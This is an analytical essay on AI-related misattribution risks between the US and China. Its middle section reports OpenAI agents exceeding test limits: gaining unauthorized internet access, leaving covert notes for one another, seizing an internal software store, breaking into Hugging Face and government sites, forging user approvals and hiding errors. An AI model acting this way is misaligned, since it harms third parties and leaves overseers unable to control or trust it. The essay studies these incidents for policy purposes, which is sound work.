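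An anonymous CNN source said the false report "almost started a war". That is one person's opinion, and an earlier boarding gives some reason to doubt it. Late in 2025, American special forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean and seized Chinese-made components that officials believed were meant for Iran's missile programme, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited by Brittiney V (2026) in *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification*. The ship sailed on and no fighting followed. But the boarders in that case found what they were looking for, whereas in 2026 armed Americans would have searched a Chinese ship during a war, found no nuclear parts and had to explain why they had come. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* predicted a serious diplomatic incident, which seems more likely than a war.

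### How a guess became an intelligence report

A language model writes a weakly supported claim as smoothly as a well-supported one. A human analyst with thin evidence may write hesitantly, and an experienced reader will notice. The second use of AI removed any such signs in this case. Schuler points out that the familiar format made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product, which officers would expect somebody to have checked.

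Mixing sources made the error harder to find. The speaker in an intercepted message may be lying and a public shipping record may be out of date, so a reader needs to know which parts of the chatbot's conclusion came from each source and which came from neither. The secret material probably also made the conclusion seem more reliable than it was. Because the chatbot used public information, someone who wanted to cause trouble between Washington and Beijing could try to plant a false shipping record where a model would find it.

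A 2015 directive on analytic standards should help, because it requires American intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources, state their uncertainty and separate evidence from their own judgements. A chatbot's inference fits badly into this scheme because it is neither evidence nor the analyst's judgement, and someone who pastes it into a report can make it look like either. Officers who read the finished report could not tell that the claim about nuclear parts, on which the operation depended, had come from a model.

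Speed is the main attraction of these tools. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, said in August 2026 that faster AI analysis allowed missions that would have been impossible years ago, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). He also warned that hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. A few months earlier, his own command had produced a false report with no enemy involvement.

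The number of people who can check reports has not grown to match. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, said the targeting career field had withered for two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* quotes him in connection with another failure in the Iran war, when the military missed an accurate note that one of its targets was a school. A careful reader with enough time could have prevented that failure, as well as the ship case, in which people believed something false.

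CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before, and The Maritime Executive reports that the services have no shared guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target identification. Different parts of the government use different tools under different rules. Under Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy, the department aims to give all three million of its civilian and military staff access to leading models.

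### Why a small error rate is not small enough

Even an accurate model will produce mostly false alarms if it looks for something rare. Suppose analysts use a model to read the manifests of 10,000 ships, of which two really carry parts for nuclear weapons. The model finds both, and it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent ships, which is about 100. The chance that a flagged ship is guilty is therefore:

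2 ÷ (2 + 100) = 2 per cent

Now suppose people check each flagged ship against a separate source, such as photographs of the loading. The check confirms every guilty ship but wrongly confirms one in 20 innocent ships.

| Separate checks | Guilty ships still flagged | Innocent ships still flagged (average) | Chance that a flagged ship is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 100 | 2% |
| One | 2 | 5 | 29% |
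| Two | 2 | 0.25 | 89% |

The improvement depends on the checks being independent of the model and of each other. An officer who reads the model's report and finds it convincing has added no new evidence, so the figure stays at 2 per cent. The same is true if a second office asks a similar chatbot about the same documents and gets the same wrong answer.

These numbers are invented, and the real analyst asked about one ship, which may already have been under suspicion. If so, it was more likely to be guilty to begin with, but the suspicion would also have made officers more willing to accept the answer.

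### Experiments on trusting a machine

Automation bias, which may have contributed to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, is stronger in some people than in others. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment that tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States and China. Participants first had to identify aircraft in a military scenario on their own. Some then received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also varied how competent the adviser was said to be, and asked participants about their knowledge and experience of AI.

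People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty, self-confidence and whether the adviser came with a strong recommendation also influenced participants.

If soldiers behave the same way, giving chatbots to three million people could make the problem worse for a while, because many people with no experience would gain only a little. Training would have to take them well beyond the basics. However, the finding may not apply to soldiers using chatbots, because the participants were members of the public and a suggestion about an aircraft is much simpler than a page of written analysis.

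*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) describes an experiment with 758 management consultants that comes closer to an analyst's work. In one task, consultants had to advise a company using a spreadsheet and interview notes, and the researchers designed the spreadsheet to suggest the wrong answer to anyone who did not read the notes carefully. About 84 per cent of those working without AI got it right, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those using GPT-4, then a leading model. Graders nevertheless gave the AI users higher marks for the quality of their written recommendations, even when the answer was wrong. A commander reading a polished report about a ship faces the same difficulty as those graders, but without the right answer to check it against.

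In 2025, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft published *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a survey of 319 people who used generative AI in office work. The participants described 936 tasks. They reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in their own ability. The survey relies on participants' memories of their own thinking, so it is weaker evidence than the two experiments. None of the three studies involved intelligence analysts working with secret material during a war.

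GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. This should reduce the number of false reports, but people may also check answers less as they get used to correct ones, so the remaining errors could spread further.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Automated systems produced false warnings long before chatbots. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, responsible for watching the satellite network and notifying his superiors of an attack, according to the AI Incident Database. Relations with Washington were terrible, and less than four weeks earlier Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard.

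Petrov reported a false alarm and later gave several reasons for doing so. He had learned that an American attack would begin with a huge number of missiles, so an attack with five made no sense. He also knew that the system was new and did not fully trust it. Operators watching the satellite images could not see any missiles, and the separate ground radars detected none. Investigators eventually concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

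Petrov did not have the power to launch anything, and some specialists think Soviet leaders would have waited for radar confirmation whatever he told them. He also admitted that he had not been sure. If the same fault had shown 500 missiles instead of five, he would have lost his best reason for thinking the alarm was false.

The officers who received the report about the Chinese ship did not know that a machine had supplied its central claim, so they had no reason to ask how often the machine was wrong. Petrov knew that he was looking at a machine's output, and he knew the machine's weaknesses. He could also compare the satellites with the radars, while the officers had a report that had already merged its sources.

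The two errors also differed in plausibility. The satellites could not assess whether an attack made sense, and their false alarm was odd enough to make Petrov suspicious. Language models learn from human writing and tend to produce text that would plausibly come next. A Chinese ship carrying weapons parts was plausible during a war with Iran, so Petrov's method of asking whether the report made sense would have failed, and somebody had to go back to the underlying intelligence.

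People have caught smaller false alarms too. An opinion article in Stars and Stripes (2023) claims that on 23 October 2023 AI-powered alert systems warned American leaders that US troops had died in an attack on bases in Iraq and Syria. Reports from people at the scene, again a separate source of information, showed that nobody had been killed. The article gives little detail.

### Would a call to Beijing have helped?

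A hotline could have corrected the mistake about the ship only if an American official had thought to ask Beijing about the cargo. Nobody was puzzled by the report, so nobody was prompted to ask. Officers planning a surprise boarding also have a good reason not to ask, since a warning would give a guilty crew time to throw the cargo overboard. Beijing could not have raised the matter either, because it did not know that the Americans suspected the ship.

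In a similar case in 1993, which did not involve a chatbot, American intelligence indicated that the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Washington raised the matter with Beijing that July, and Jiang Zemin denied it. The Americans did not believe him, and their navy followed the ship for weeks. When it docked in Saudi Arabia, an inspection with American experts present found none of the chemicals, but the United States did not apologise.

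Jiang's denial was true, but it did not change American minds. Still, after a long quarrel, asking led to an inspection that both governments had accepted, and no American forces stormed the ship. A call in 2026 might have produced something similar, such as a search in the next port. The Americans would also have had to state their evidence, and an official preparing to read it to a Chinese general would have wanted to know where it came from. Checking the evidence again inside the Pentagon might have been more useful than China's answer.

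An easier safeguard would be to always require an officer who did not write the report to check that the original intelligence supports its claim before an operation against another country's ship. This would take time, perhaps hours, and in some cases the ship would get away, but it would not need any cooperation from China.

### How China has used the case

The Chinese commentary in Global Times was fairly mild for a story about armed Americans preparing to board a Chinese ship. Shen Yi, who studies cyberspace governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Feng that AI becomes risky when speed takes precedence over verification. He called cooperation on AI safety a practical requirement for managing crises and said it need not involve sharing algorithms, military models or sensitive data. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommended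 the traditional practice of checking information against several sources. The tone may have been mild because the article appeared on 20 September, four days before Xi Jinping was due in Washington.

Huxiu presents the ship case as the origin of the AI incident channel that the two governments agreed on. Its argument rests mainly on timing. CNN published its story on 18 September, negotiators met in New York on 20 September, and China announced the agreement on 26 September. The commentary concedes that neither government has connected the two events. Its summary also wrongly dates the near-boarding to September 2025.

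Some officials had known about the near-boarding since the spring, so it could have influenced American negotiators before the public heard of it, but no public evidence shows that it did. The Jerusalem Post wrote on 19 September that Trump and Xi were expected to discuss AI, and experts had been proposing a US–China channel on AI since at least 2024. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models that July also gave negotiators another possible motive.

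## Harm done by an AI system that no state directed

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for the answers to a hacking test. Nobody had told them to break in, and OpenAI didn't know that they had for more than a week. If the victim had been in China, the Chinese government would have had good reasons to suspect an American operation.

### What the victim saw

Hugging Face wrote its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before it knew whose agent had attacked it. The disclosure describes an intruder that carried out thousands of actions from many short-lived machines and sent its commands through public online services. The intruder collected login details and moved between internal systems over a weekend. Investigators had to separate the real damage from decoy activity.

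A government's hackers could leave much the same traces. They use machines in several countries to hide where an attack comes from. They prefer to use real accounts, because a normal login sets off fewer alarms, and to attack on weekends, when fewer defenders are on duty. OpenAI's agents used leaked accounts because they had found them online, and presumably acted on a weekend only because their test was running then.

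The agents also took private data and made no demands. Criminals usually want money and activists usually want attention, so data theft by an intruder who seeks neither looks like espionage.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, later wrote that the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory "given the sophistication of the agent", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. That suspicion was correct, but an official in Beijing who found an equally skilled agent in a Chinese bank might have suspected the US National Security Agency, which China had already accused of breaking into its national time centre.

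### How the two companies found the author

OpenAI's technical report, published in August, shows that the company had several chances to notice earlier:

- In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software. A team at OpenAI saw some of this, along with internet access that the company had not allowed.
- On 27 June an alarm led staff to one of the hacking tests. They advised that there was no need to stop it.
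- On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the software store offline. Staff found that somebody had taken control of it, repaired it, and resumed the tests on 7 July.
- From 8 July agents reached the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.
- On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.

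Another alarm on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to discover, the next day, Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored with a third company. They warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own investigation. The name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account also appeared in Hugging Face's records. Reuters' sources, whom Fox Business quotes, date the companies' first contact to 20 July and do not mention the customer's enquiry three days earlier.

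The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of software. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update on 28 July that they also got into four accounts at other companies. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and data. Huxiu reports that there were about 1,200 agents and that about 700 of them reached the internet.

Nine days passed after the first intrusion before the companies matched it to OpenAI's agents, although both wanted to find the source and neither had a reason to distrust the other. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know which model had produced them, and OpenAI did not know what its agents had done.

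### Four possible authors

When an investigator finds an AI agent in a network, there are four possible explanations. The model may have done something that nobody asked for, its user may have ordered the attack, its developer may have ordered it or lost control of a test, or a state may have directed the user or the developer. The roles of user, developer and state can overlap. OpenAI was both developer and user in July, and a spy agency can rent a model.

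The most useful evidence is the instruction that the agent received. Suppose an agent breaks into a health agency's computers. If somebody had asked it for last year's prescription figures, the agent went beyond its task. If somebody had asked it to break in, a person carried out the attack with AI's help, and the investigator still has to find out whom that person works for.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can show | Where it fails |
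|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and the model's written reasoning | The company running the model, or the user if the model runs on the user's own machines | Whether anybody asked for the harm | A user with an open model can delete them |
| Signs of which model it was | The victim, with confirmation from the developer | Which developer to ask | Many people use the same model |
| Account and payment records | The AI company, resellers and banks | Who the user was | Accounts may be stolen or resold |
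| Bills for computing | Cloud companies | Who paid for the machines | The agent may be running on hijacked machines |
| Test schedules and staff messages | The developer | Whether a test got out of control | The developer may not look, or may not share |
| Orders, contracts and intercepted messages | The state concerned and rival intelligence agencies | Whether officials directed the attack | Finding none proves little |

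The victim has the least of this information. Hugging Face could not tell whether its attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open model. It also had trouble analysing its own evidence, because commercial models' safety filters blocked real attack commands. Its investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from a Chinese company, to analyse the attack by American AI.

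The developer holds the most evidence and can decide how much of it others see. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to review the agents' behaviour, but only for 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). A later Fortune article (2026) reported that the three reviewers had only a few days at OpenAI's offices. Their review did not cover the agents' separate break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

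If the victim were in one country and the AI company in the other, access to these records would depend on governments. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval. American investigators who traced an agent to a Hangzhou company would therefore need the Chinese government's permission to see logs that might show the government was not responsible. Chinese investigators with a complaint about OpenAI would depend on the company and the US government for its records.

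### Other incidents up to autumn 2026

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counts incidents in which people lost control of an AI system. It had recorded 1,664 by 9 August 2026, Huxiu reports. It recorded 306 in July, almost double the total of about 158 in June. The count covers systems that escaped their users' control, lied, ignored instructions or acted harmfully, according to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

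That definition is broad. Huxiu's examples include agents that forged a user's approval or gave themselves extra permissions, and most of the incidents did no real damage. A chatbot that lies to its user would not be mistaken for a Chinese attack. The total also depends on what people report, and the news about Hugging Face may have prompted more reports in July. The count is reasonable evidence that agents often exceed their instructions, but it is a poor measure of how often they harm people other than their users.

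On 16 September OpenAI began publishing accounts of such behaviour in its own models, releasing *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports covering the previous six months. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, the reports concern unreleased models that hid errors, misused login details or moved files online during training and testing.

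In August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had exceeded the intended limits of tests run by two partner organisations. The same week, Britain's AI Security Institute revealed that an agent in a safety test had sent malicious files to real people (Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026)).

The incidents most relevant to misattribution involved government websites. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report of at least four further cases in which OpenAI's agents hacked or tried to hack government and university sites without being instructed to. One case involved an Australian government service, and Aleinikov's *Rogue AI Agents Hacked a Government Website (2026)* reports that both OpenAI and Australia's prime minister confirmed it.

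Investigators at the company Asymmetric Security then spent 48 hours examining the public traces. Their report, *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), describes activity from March to September, including attempts on the websites of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the International Energy Agency. The agents were apparently looking for health and trade statistics. They got into some systems that organisations use to prepare their websites. Some of their methods erased records or put them out of reach, so the investigators could not rule out that the agents had accessed sensitive data.

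No public account of these incidents shows a victim blaming a foreign government. But most of the known victims were in the United States or allied countries, and the developer was an American company that admitted its part. A Chinese ministry would be more likely to suspect a foreign government if a foreign AI agent probed a government health agency for months and left gaps in the records.

### The "Robot Insurgency" exercise

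RAND has tested how American officials might react before they know who is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise that began in spring 2025. The 50 participants played the president's most senior security advisers. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them at the senior level the report calls principals, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

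In the first half, participants learned that a huge cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. Nobody could tell them who had done it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anybody's control were responsible, and that the agents were spreading around the world and taking over factories.

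The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected author | Preferred response | China's place in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to forestall China elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| An AI agent that nobody controls | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

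Participants saw that mobilising against China in the Taiwan Strait would wreck the cooperation they would need if the attacker turned out to be a runaway agent. Fear of further attacks also pushed them towards more aggressive choices, although they knew no more about who or what the attacker was.

Participants found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of military communications and cutting off data centres that the attacker might have reached. In every run, they wanted a back channel to Beijing, set up beforehand, for discussing rogue AI. In one run, they pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have broken into the telephone networks too.

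These results are suggestive at best. Smith and colleagues do not report how many participants suspected China. The participants all played American officials, and they had come to an exercise about advanced AI, which may have made a runaway agent easier to imagine than in a real crisis. The organisers told them the answer after a week, whereas OpenAI and Hugging Face needed nine days and each other's records to work it out.

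### Who is responsible in law

International law also starts from the question of who acted. The main rules are in the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as binding custom. Under these rules, a state is responsible when an act counts as its own and breaks one of its obligations.

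The acts of an army or ministry count as the state's even when officials exceed their orders. If a PLA unit's AI agent escaped from a test and damaged an American port, China could therefore hardly avoid responsibility by arguing that nobody had ordered the damage. The same would probably be true if the agent belonged to a government institute that tests models.

A private company's acts count as the state's only if the state instructed, directed or controlled them. The International Court of Justice applied this test strictly in 1986. It found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua but was not responsible for their abuses, because it had not controlled the particular operations. A Chinese subsidy for an AI company, or a Pentagon contract with an American one, would not by itself make the state responsible for what the company's runaway agent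 did.

A state can still be at fault for what it fails to prevent. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed more than 40 sailors. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but its 1949 Corfu Channel judgment held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. Applied to AI, this would require Beijing or Washington to act, or at least give warning, once it knows that an agent on its territory is harming the other country.

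Governments disagree about how far this duty applies to computer networks. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States and China, included a version of it in a list of voluntary norms. Britain said in 2021 that states had not yet made it a binding rule for cyberspace. Where the duty does apply, it depends on a state's knowledge of the harm. An American hotline call about an AI agent in Hangzhou would give Beijing that knowledge and trigger the duty, so a cautious Chinese official might have one more reason not to answer.

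The rule on instructions and control refers to persons and groups of persons, so it is also unclear how it applies to a private company's AI. Suppose a ministry hires a company to gather public statistics, and the company's agent breaks into a foreign server to get them. Lawyers could treat the agent as a tool and ask what the ministry told the company, or they could compare it to a contractor who exceeded his instructions. It is also unclear how closely a state must supervise AI laboratories before anything goes wrong. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May and June, but that does not mean the American government knew.

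A country that retaliates against the wrong state breaks the law, even if it made an honest mistake. American forces destroyed Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988 after blaming Iran for a missile that hit a tanker and a mine that damaged a frigate. In 2003, the International Court of Justice found that the evidence of Iran's responsibility was insufficient to support a claim of self-defence.

### A near danger or a speculative one

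Some security specialists think people exaggerate the threat from rogue agents. The experts in CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) accept that the risks are real but argue that testing and familiar security measures can largely control them. An expert named Woodward told Scientific American that the agent at Hugging Face had not invented a wholly new hacking method, although its persistence and its skill at combining weaknesses stood out. OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test, and it believes the monitoring on its public products would have caught the attack.

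In September 2026, Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals through the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue for much more serious cases, in which an AI system interferes with nuclear command networks or starts a military cyber operation. A government might then have only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country could mistake the response for an attack.

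The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) defines loss of control as a model breaking its limits so far that its operators can no longer prevent the harm, and says this would probably not happen overnight. By that definition, OpenAI came close to losing control in July, then recovered when its staff understood what was happening and shut the agents down.

AI agents have already broken into other people's systems without anyone asking them to. Disabled safeguards, which sceptics point to, explain the Hugging Face case better than the Australian one, where the agents seem to have been looking up statistics rather than taking a hacking test. The military danger is still conjecture. No rogue agent is known to have killed anyone or shut down a power grid, and the 26 deaths that led RAND's participants to consider war were fictional.

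Better security would reduce the number of incidents, but a government trying to identify who caused one would still depend on the developer to notice and admit responsibility quickly. In one case, OpenAI did both within two days of its last alarm. In another, however, Fortune reported in September that OpenAI appeared to have chosen not to disclose that its agents had used a German wiki as a message board, although researchers saw signs that its employees had probably found out and shut the agents down.

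## Whether a denial would be believed and whether a mistake would escalate

OpenAI's admission settled who had broken into Hugging Face, because companies rarely confess to break-ins they did not commit. An investigator learns much less from a denial. If Washington asked Beijing about a cyberattack, Beijing would deny involvement whether or not it was responsible.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

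Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) uses a simple model to examine whether cheap talk can prevent a war. One state decides how much disputed territory to seize, and a second state then accepts the loss or fights. The first state does not know how willing the second is to fight, so it may seize too much and start a war that neither wanted.

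Fearon then let the second state announce beforehand what it would fight for. The first state learned nothing from the announcement and seized as much as before, because a state that would never fight has every reason to make the same threats as one that would. The same argument applies to guilt. If Washington held back whenever Beijing denied an attack, Beijing would also deny attacks it had carried out.

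German leaders discounted a true warning for this reason in July 1914. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not accept military action against Serbia by Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had told Germany's ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor also avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war, because he did not want to reveal how strongly Germany was backing Austria. For a similar reason, an American president considering a strike on China might hesitate to call Beijing.

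A signal is informative if a state would be less willing to send it when it is false. Fearon's examples include mobilising troops and making public commitments that leaders would suffer for breaking. These show that a state is prepared to fight, and they can also make war more likely. An accused government needs to show that it does not want to fight. The political scientist Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), argued that a state can reassure a rival by making a concession that an aggressive state would be unwilling to make. Mikhail Gorbachev did this in December 1988, when he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops.

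In the invented Guam case, Beijing could have called off the exercise near Taiwan and sent its ships home. Leaving would have defeated the purpose of the attack if the PLA had cut off the fuel to slow an American response over Taiwan, whereas an innocent PLA would have lost only some training. But Chinese leaders might still have refused, because they would have appeared to back down over Taiwan in response to an accusation they knew to be false.

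Cheap talk is sometimes useful. Fearon notes that it can credibly show a willingness to negotiate, and that states with repeated dealings may tell the truth to protect their reputations. Milley's reassurance to Li in 2020 was cheap talk, and so was the American explanation of the Belgrade bombing, which many people in China rejected.

### How much a denial is worth

An invented example shows the difference between a bare denial and one with evidence. Suppose American analysts think there is a 60 per cent chance that China ordered an attack. Innocent governments always deny such accusations, and guilty ones deny them 95 per cent of the time. In 100 cases like this one, the 60 guilty governments issue 57 denials and the 40 innocent governments issue 40. After a denial, the chance of guilt is:

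57 ÷ (57 + 40) = 59 per cent

The denial has lowered suspicion by about one percentage point. Now suppose that China also supplies evidence that 70 per cent of innocent governments could produce, but only 10 per cent of guilty ones. That means 28 innocent governments and 6 guilty ones:

6 ÷ (6 + 28) = 18 per cent

This is a large change, though an 18 per cent chance that a rival has attacked would still worry a president.

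Once the analysts expect evidence, a government that denies the attack without providing any looks worse than before. If everyone who can produce the evidence does so, 51 guilty governments and 12 innocent ones are left:

51 ÷ (51 + 12) = 81 per cent

Those 12 innocent governments may have lost the records or may be protecting a secret. Analysts who know a secret is involved should be slower to draw conclusions from a refusal.

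Forgery weakens the evidence. If AI tools allowed 40 per cent of guilty governments to produce convincing logs, supplying logs would lower suspicion only to 46 per cent. Admissions in other cases would make a denial more informative. If half of all guilty governments admitted responsibility, a denial alone would lower suspicion to 43 per cent.

### Evidence that is hard to fake

After an AI incident, the agent's instructions and the developer's records would be good evidence, but a rival would find records held by somebody else more convincing. For instance, a cloud company in a third country could confirm who rented the computers and when.

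Companies could also prepare for an accusation. Each day, a company could compute a short code, called a hash, from its logs and deposit it with somebody abroad. Changing even one line of the logs would change the hash, so investigators could tell whether anyone had edited them after the incident. They still could not tell whether the original entries were false.

Governments have reasons to withhold such evidence even when it would clear them. Fearon points out that states conceal their capabilities when disclosure would leave them militarily vulnerable. Even a civilian company's logs might reveal how closely the Chinese authorities watch their own AI laboratories.

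*Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock 2026) explains that victims of cyberattacks often cannot fully justify their accusations, because doing so could draw attention to unfixed weaknesses or reveal how they detected the intruder. If Washington withheld its best evidence, an innocent Beijing would have to disprove the accusation without seeing that evidence.

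Governments have also denied things that nearly everyone knew to be true. Sukin and Hedgecock mention the soldiers without insignia who appeared in Ukraine, whose Russian origin was hardly in question. Such denials give a government political cover even when its rival is certain, but they also make honest denials harder to believe.

### How a wrong accusation could lead to war

A president who wrongly believed China was responsible for an incident could still respond with a protest or sanctions instead of force. One reason to choose force would be the fear that China was about to strike again.

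In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether two sides that both prefer peace could frighten each other into fighting. He imagined a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. The burglar would rather leave, and the householder would rather let him. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other fears him.

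The danger depends on how much a side gains by striking first. Suppose a government would lose 100 points if its rival struck first, 60 if it struck first itself, and nothing if neither attacked. Waiting is better as long as it puts the chance of an attack below 60 per cent. If new weapons made surprise more valuable, so that the government would lose only 30 points by striking first, striking would be better once that chance passed 30 per cent.

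A cyberattack wrongly blamed on China might raise Washington's estimate from 10 per cent to 35 per cent. Washington would put its forces on alert. Beijing would notice, raise its own estimate and begin its own preparations, which would seem to confirm American fears.

Better-protected forces reduce the advantage of attacking first. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), Schelling wanted nuclear forces that could survive an attack, so that they would not have to go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" at every false alarm. Protection works less well for hacking tools, because a single software update may close a secret way into a rival's network. A government that fears losing its access has a reason to use it early.

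More time would also help leaders avoid mistakes. Schelling's *The strategy of conflict* (1960) describes a warning system that may mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or the reverse. On a fixed budget, rules that reduce one error generally increase the other. An officer with an hour can look again and avoid both, but an exchange between automated systems might leave only minutes. The Jerusalem Post reports that Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. In November 2024, Biden and Xi endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but that principle does not cover attacks on the networks that carry the orders.

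### Nuclear and conventional forces on the same network

Nuclear and conventional forces are entangled when they share missiles, bases or communications. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Entanglement* also uses the term for the threats that conventional weapons pose to nuclear forces or the systems that control them.

American early-warning satellites can detect both nuclear and conventional missiles. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, argues that China or Russia would have strong reasons to attack such warning systems in a conventional war. Beijing might only want to get its conventional missiles past American defences, while Washington might think China was blinding it before a nuclear strike. Acton calls this a misinterpreted warning.

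The United States also plans for operations to destroy enemy nuclear weapons before they can be launched. If it feared losing the systems needed for these operations, it might carry them out while it still could. Acton does not believe they would succeed, because China and Russia would still have enough weapons to retaliate. He worries that political leaders might not understand how likely the operations were to fail.

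*Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton 2020) describes three ways a government could wrongly conclude that its nuclear forces were under cyberattack. It could mistake spying for sabotage, malware could spread accidentally from a conventional military network to a nuclear one, or it could blame a rival for a third party's operation. An AI agent that went beyond its instructions could create the same impression, particularly if investigators traced the agent to a company in the rival country.

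American forces could also mistake a nuclear weapon for a conventional one, because China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton imagines them destroying DF-26s they believed were conventional and then finding that they had hit nuclear weapons. A wrong accusation after an AI incident could start the conventional fighting in which such mistakes become likely.

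### Evidence that states hold back

These arguments are about what could happen. Most of the experiments and statistics on cyberattacks suggest that people and governments usually respond with restraint.

**Surveys of the public.** In an experiment published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described to about 1,000 respondents attacks that caused the same damage by different means, such as hacking or an airstrike. Support for retaliation was lower after cyberattacks than after physical attacks, according to Hedgecock and Sukin's summary in *Responding to Uncertainty*. Marks (2019) reports in the Washington Post newsletter *The Cybersecurity 202* that many respondents would not support even digital retaliation, often because they feared that a long cyberwar would hurt the United States more than its enemies.

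Kreps and Das found in *Warring from the virtual to the real* that American casualties greatly increased support for airstrikes after a cyberattack. In *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, Leal and Musgrave (2023) varied several features of an attack at once and found that Americans generally preferred to retaliate in kind, but supported stronger measures as damage and deaths increased. Respondents also favoured harsher treatment of states than of individual hackers, so wrongly blaming a state would tend to increase demands for retaliation.

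Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness built a dataset of real cyber incidents between pairs of rival states, recording who attacked whom and how severe each attack was. Benjamin Jensen later helped them expand it. In a 2014 article covering 2001 to 2011, Valeriano and Maness found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rivals had engaged in cyber conflict, and that the attacks were limited. In a 2019 study for the Cato Institute, Valeriano and Jensen concluded that "attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them", as Marks reports. Governments rarely responded with a more serious cyberattack, and even more rarely with conventional force.

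Jensen and Valeriano (2019) go further in *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, arguing from simulations and surveys that hacking lets leaders respond without using military force. The United States responded this way after Iran shot down one of its drones in 2019.

The dataset is good evidence that ordinary cyber conflict rarely leads to war. It is less useful for studying false accusations, because researchers can include only incidents that became public and usually have to rely on attributions made by others. If a government blamed the wrong state and nobody found out, the dataset would list the wrong state as the attacker.

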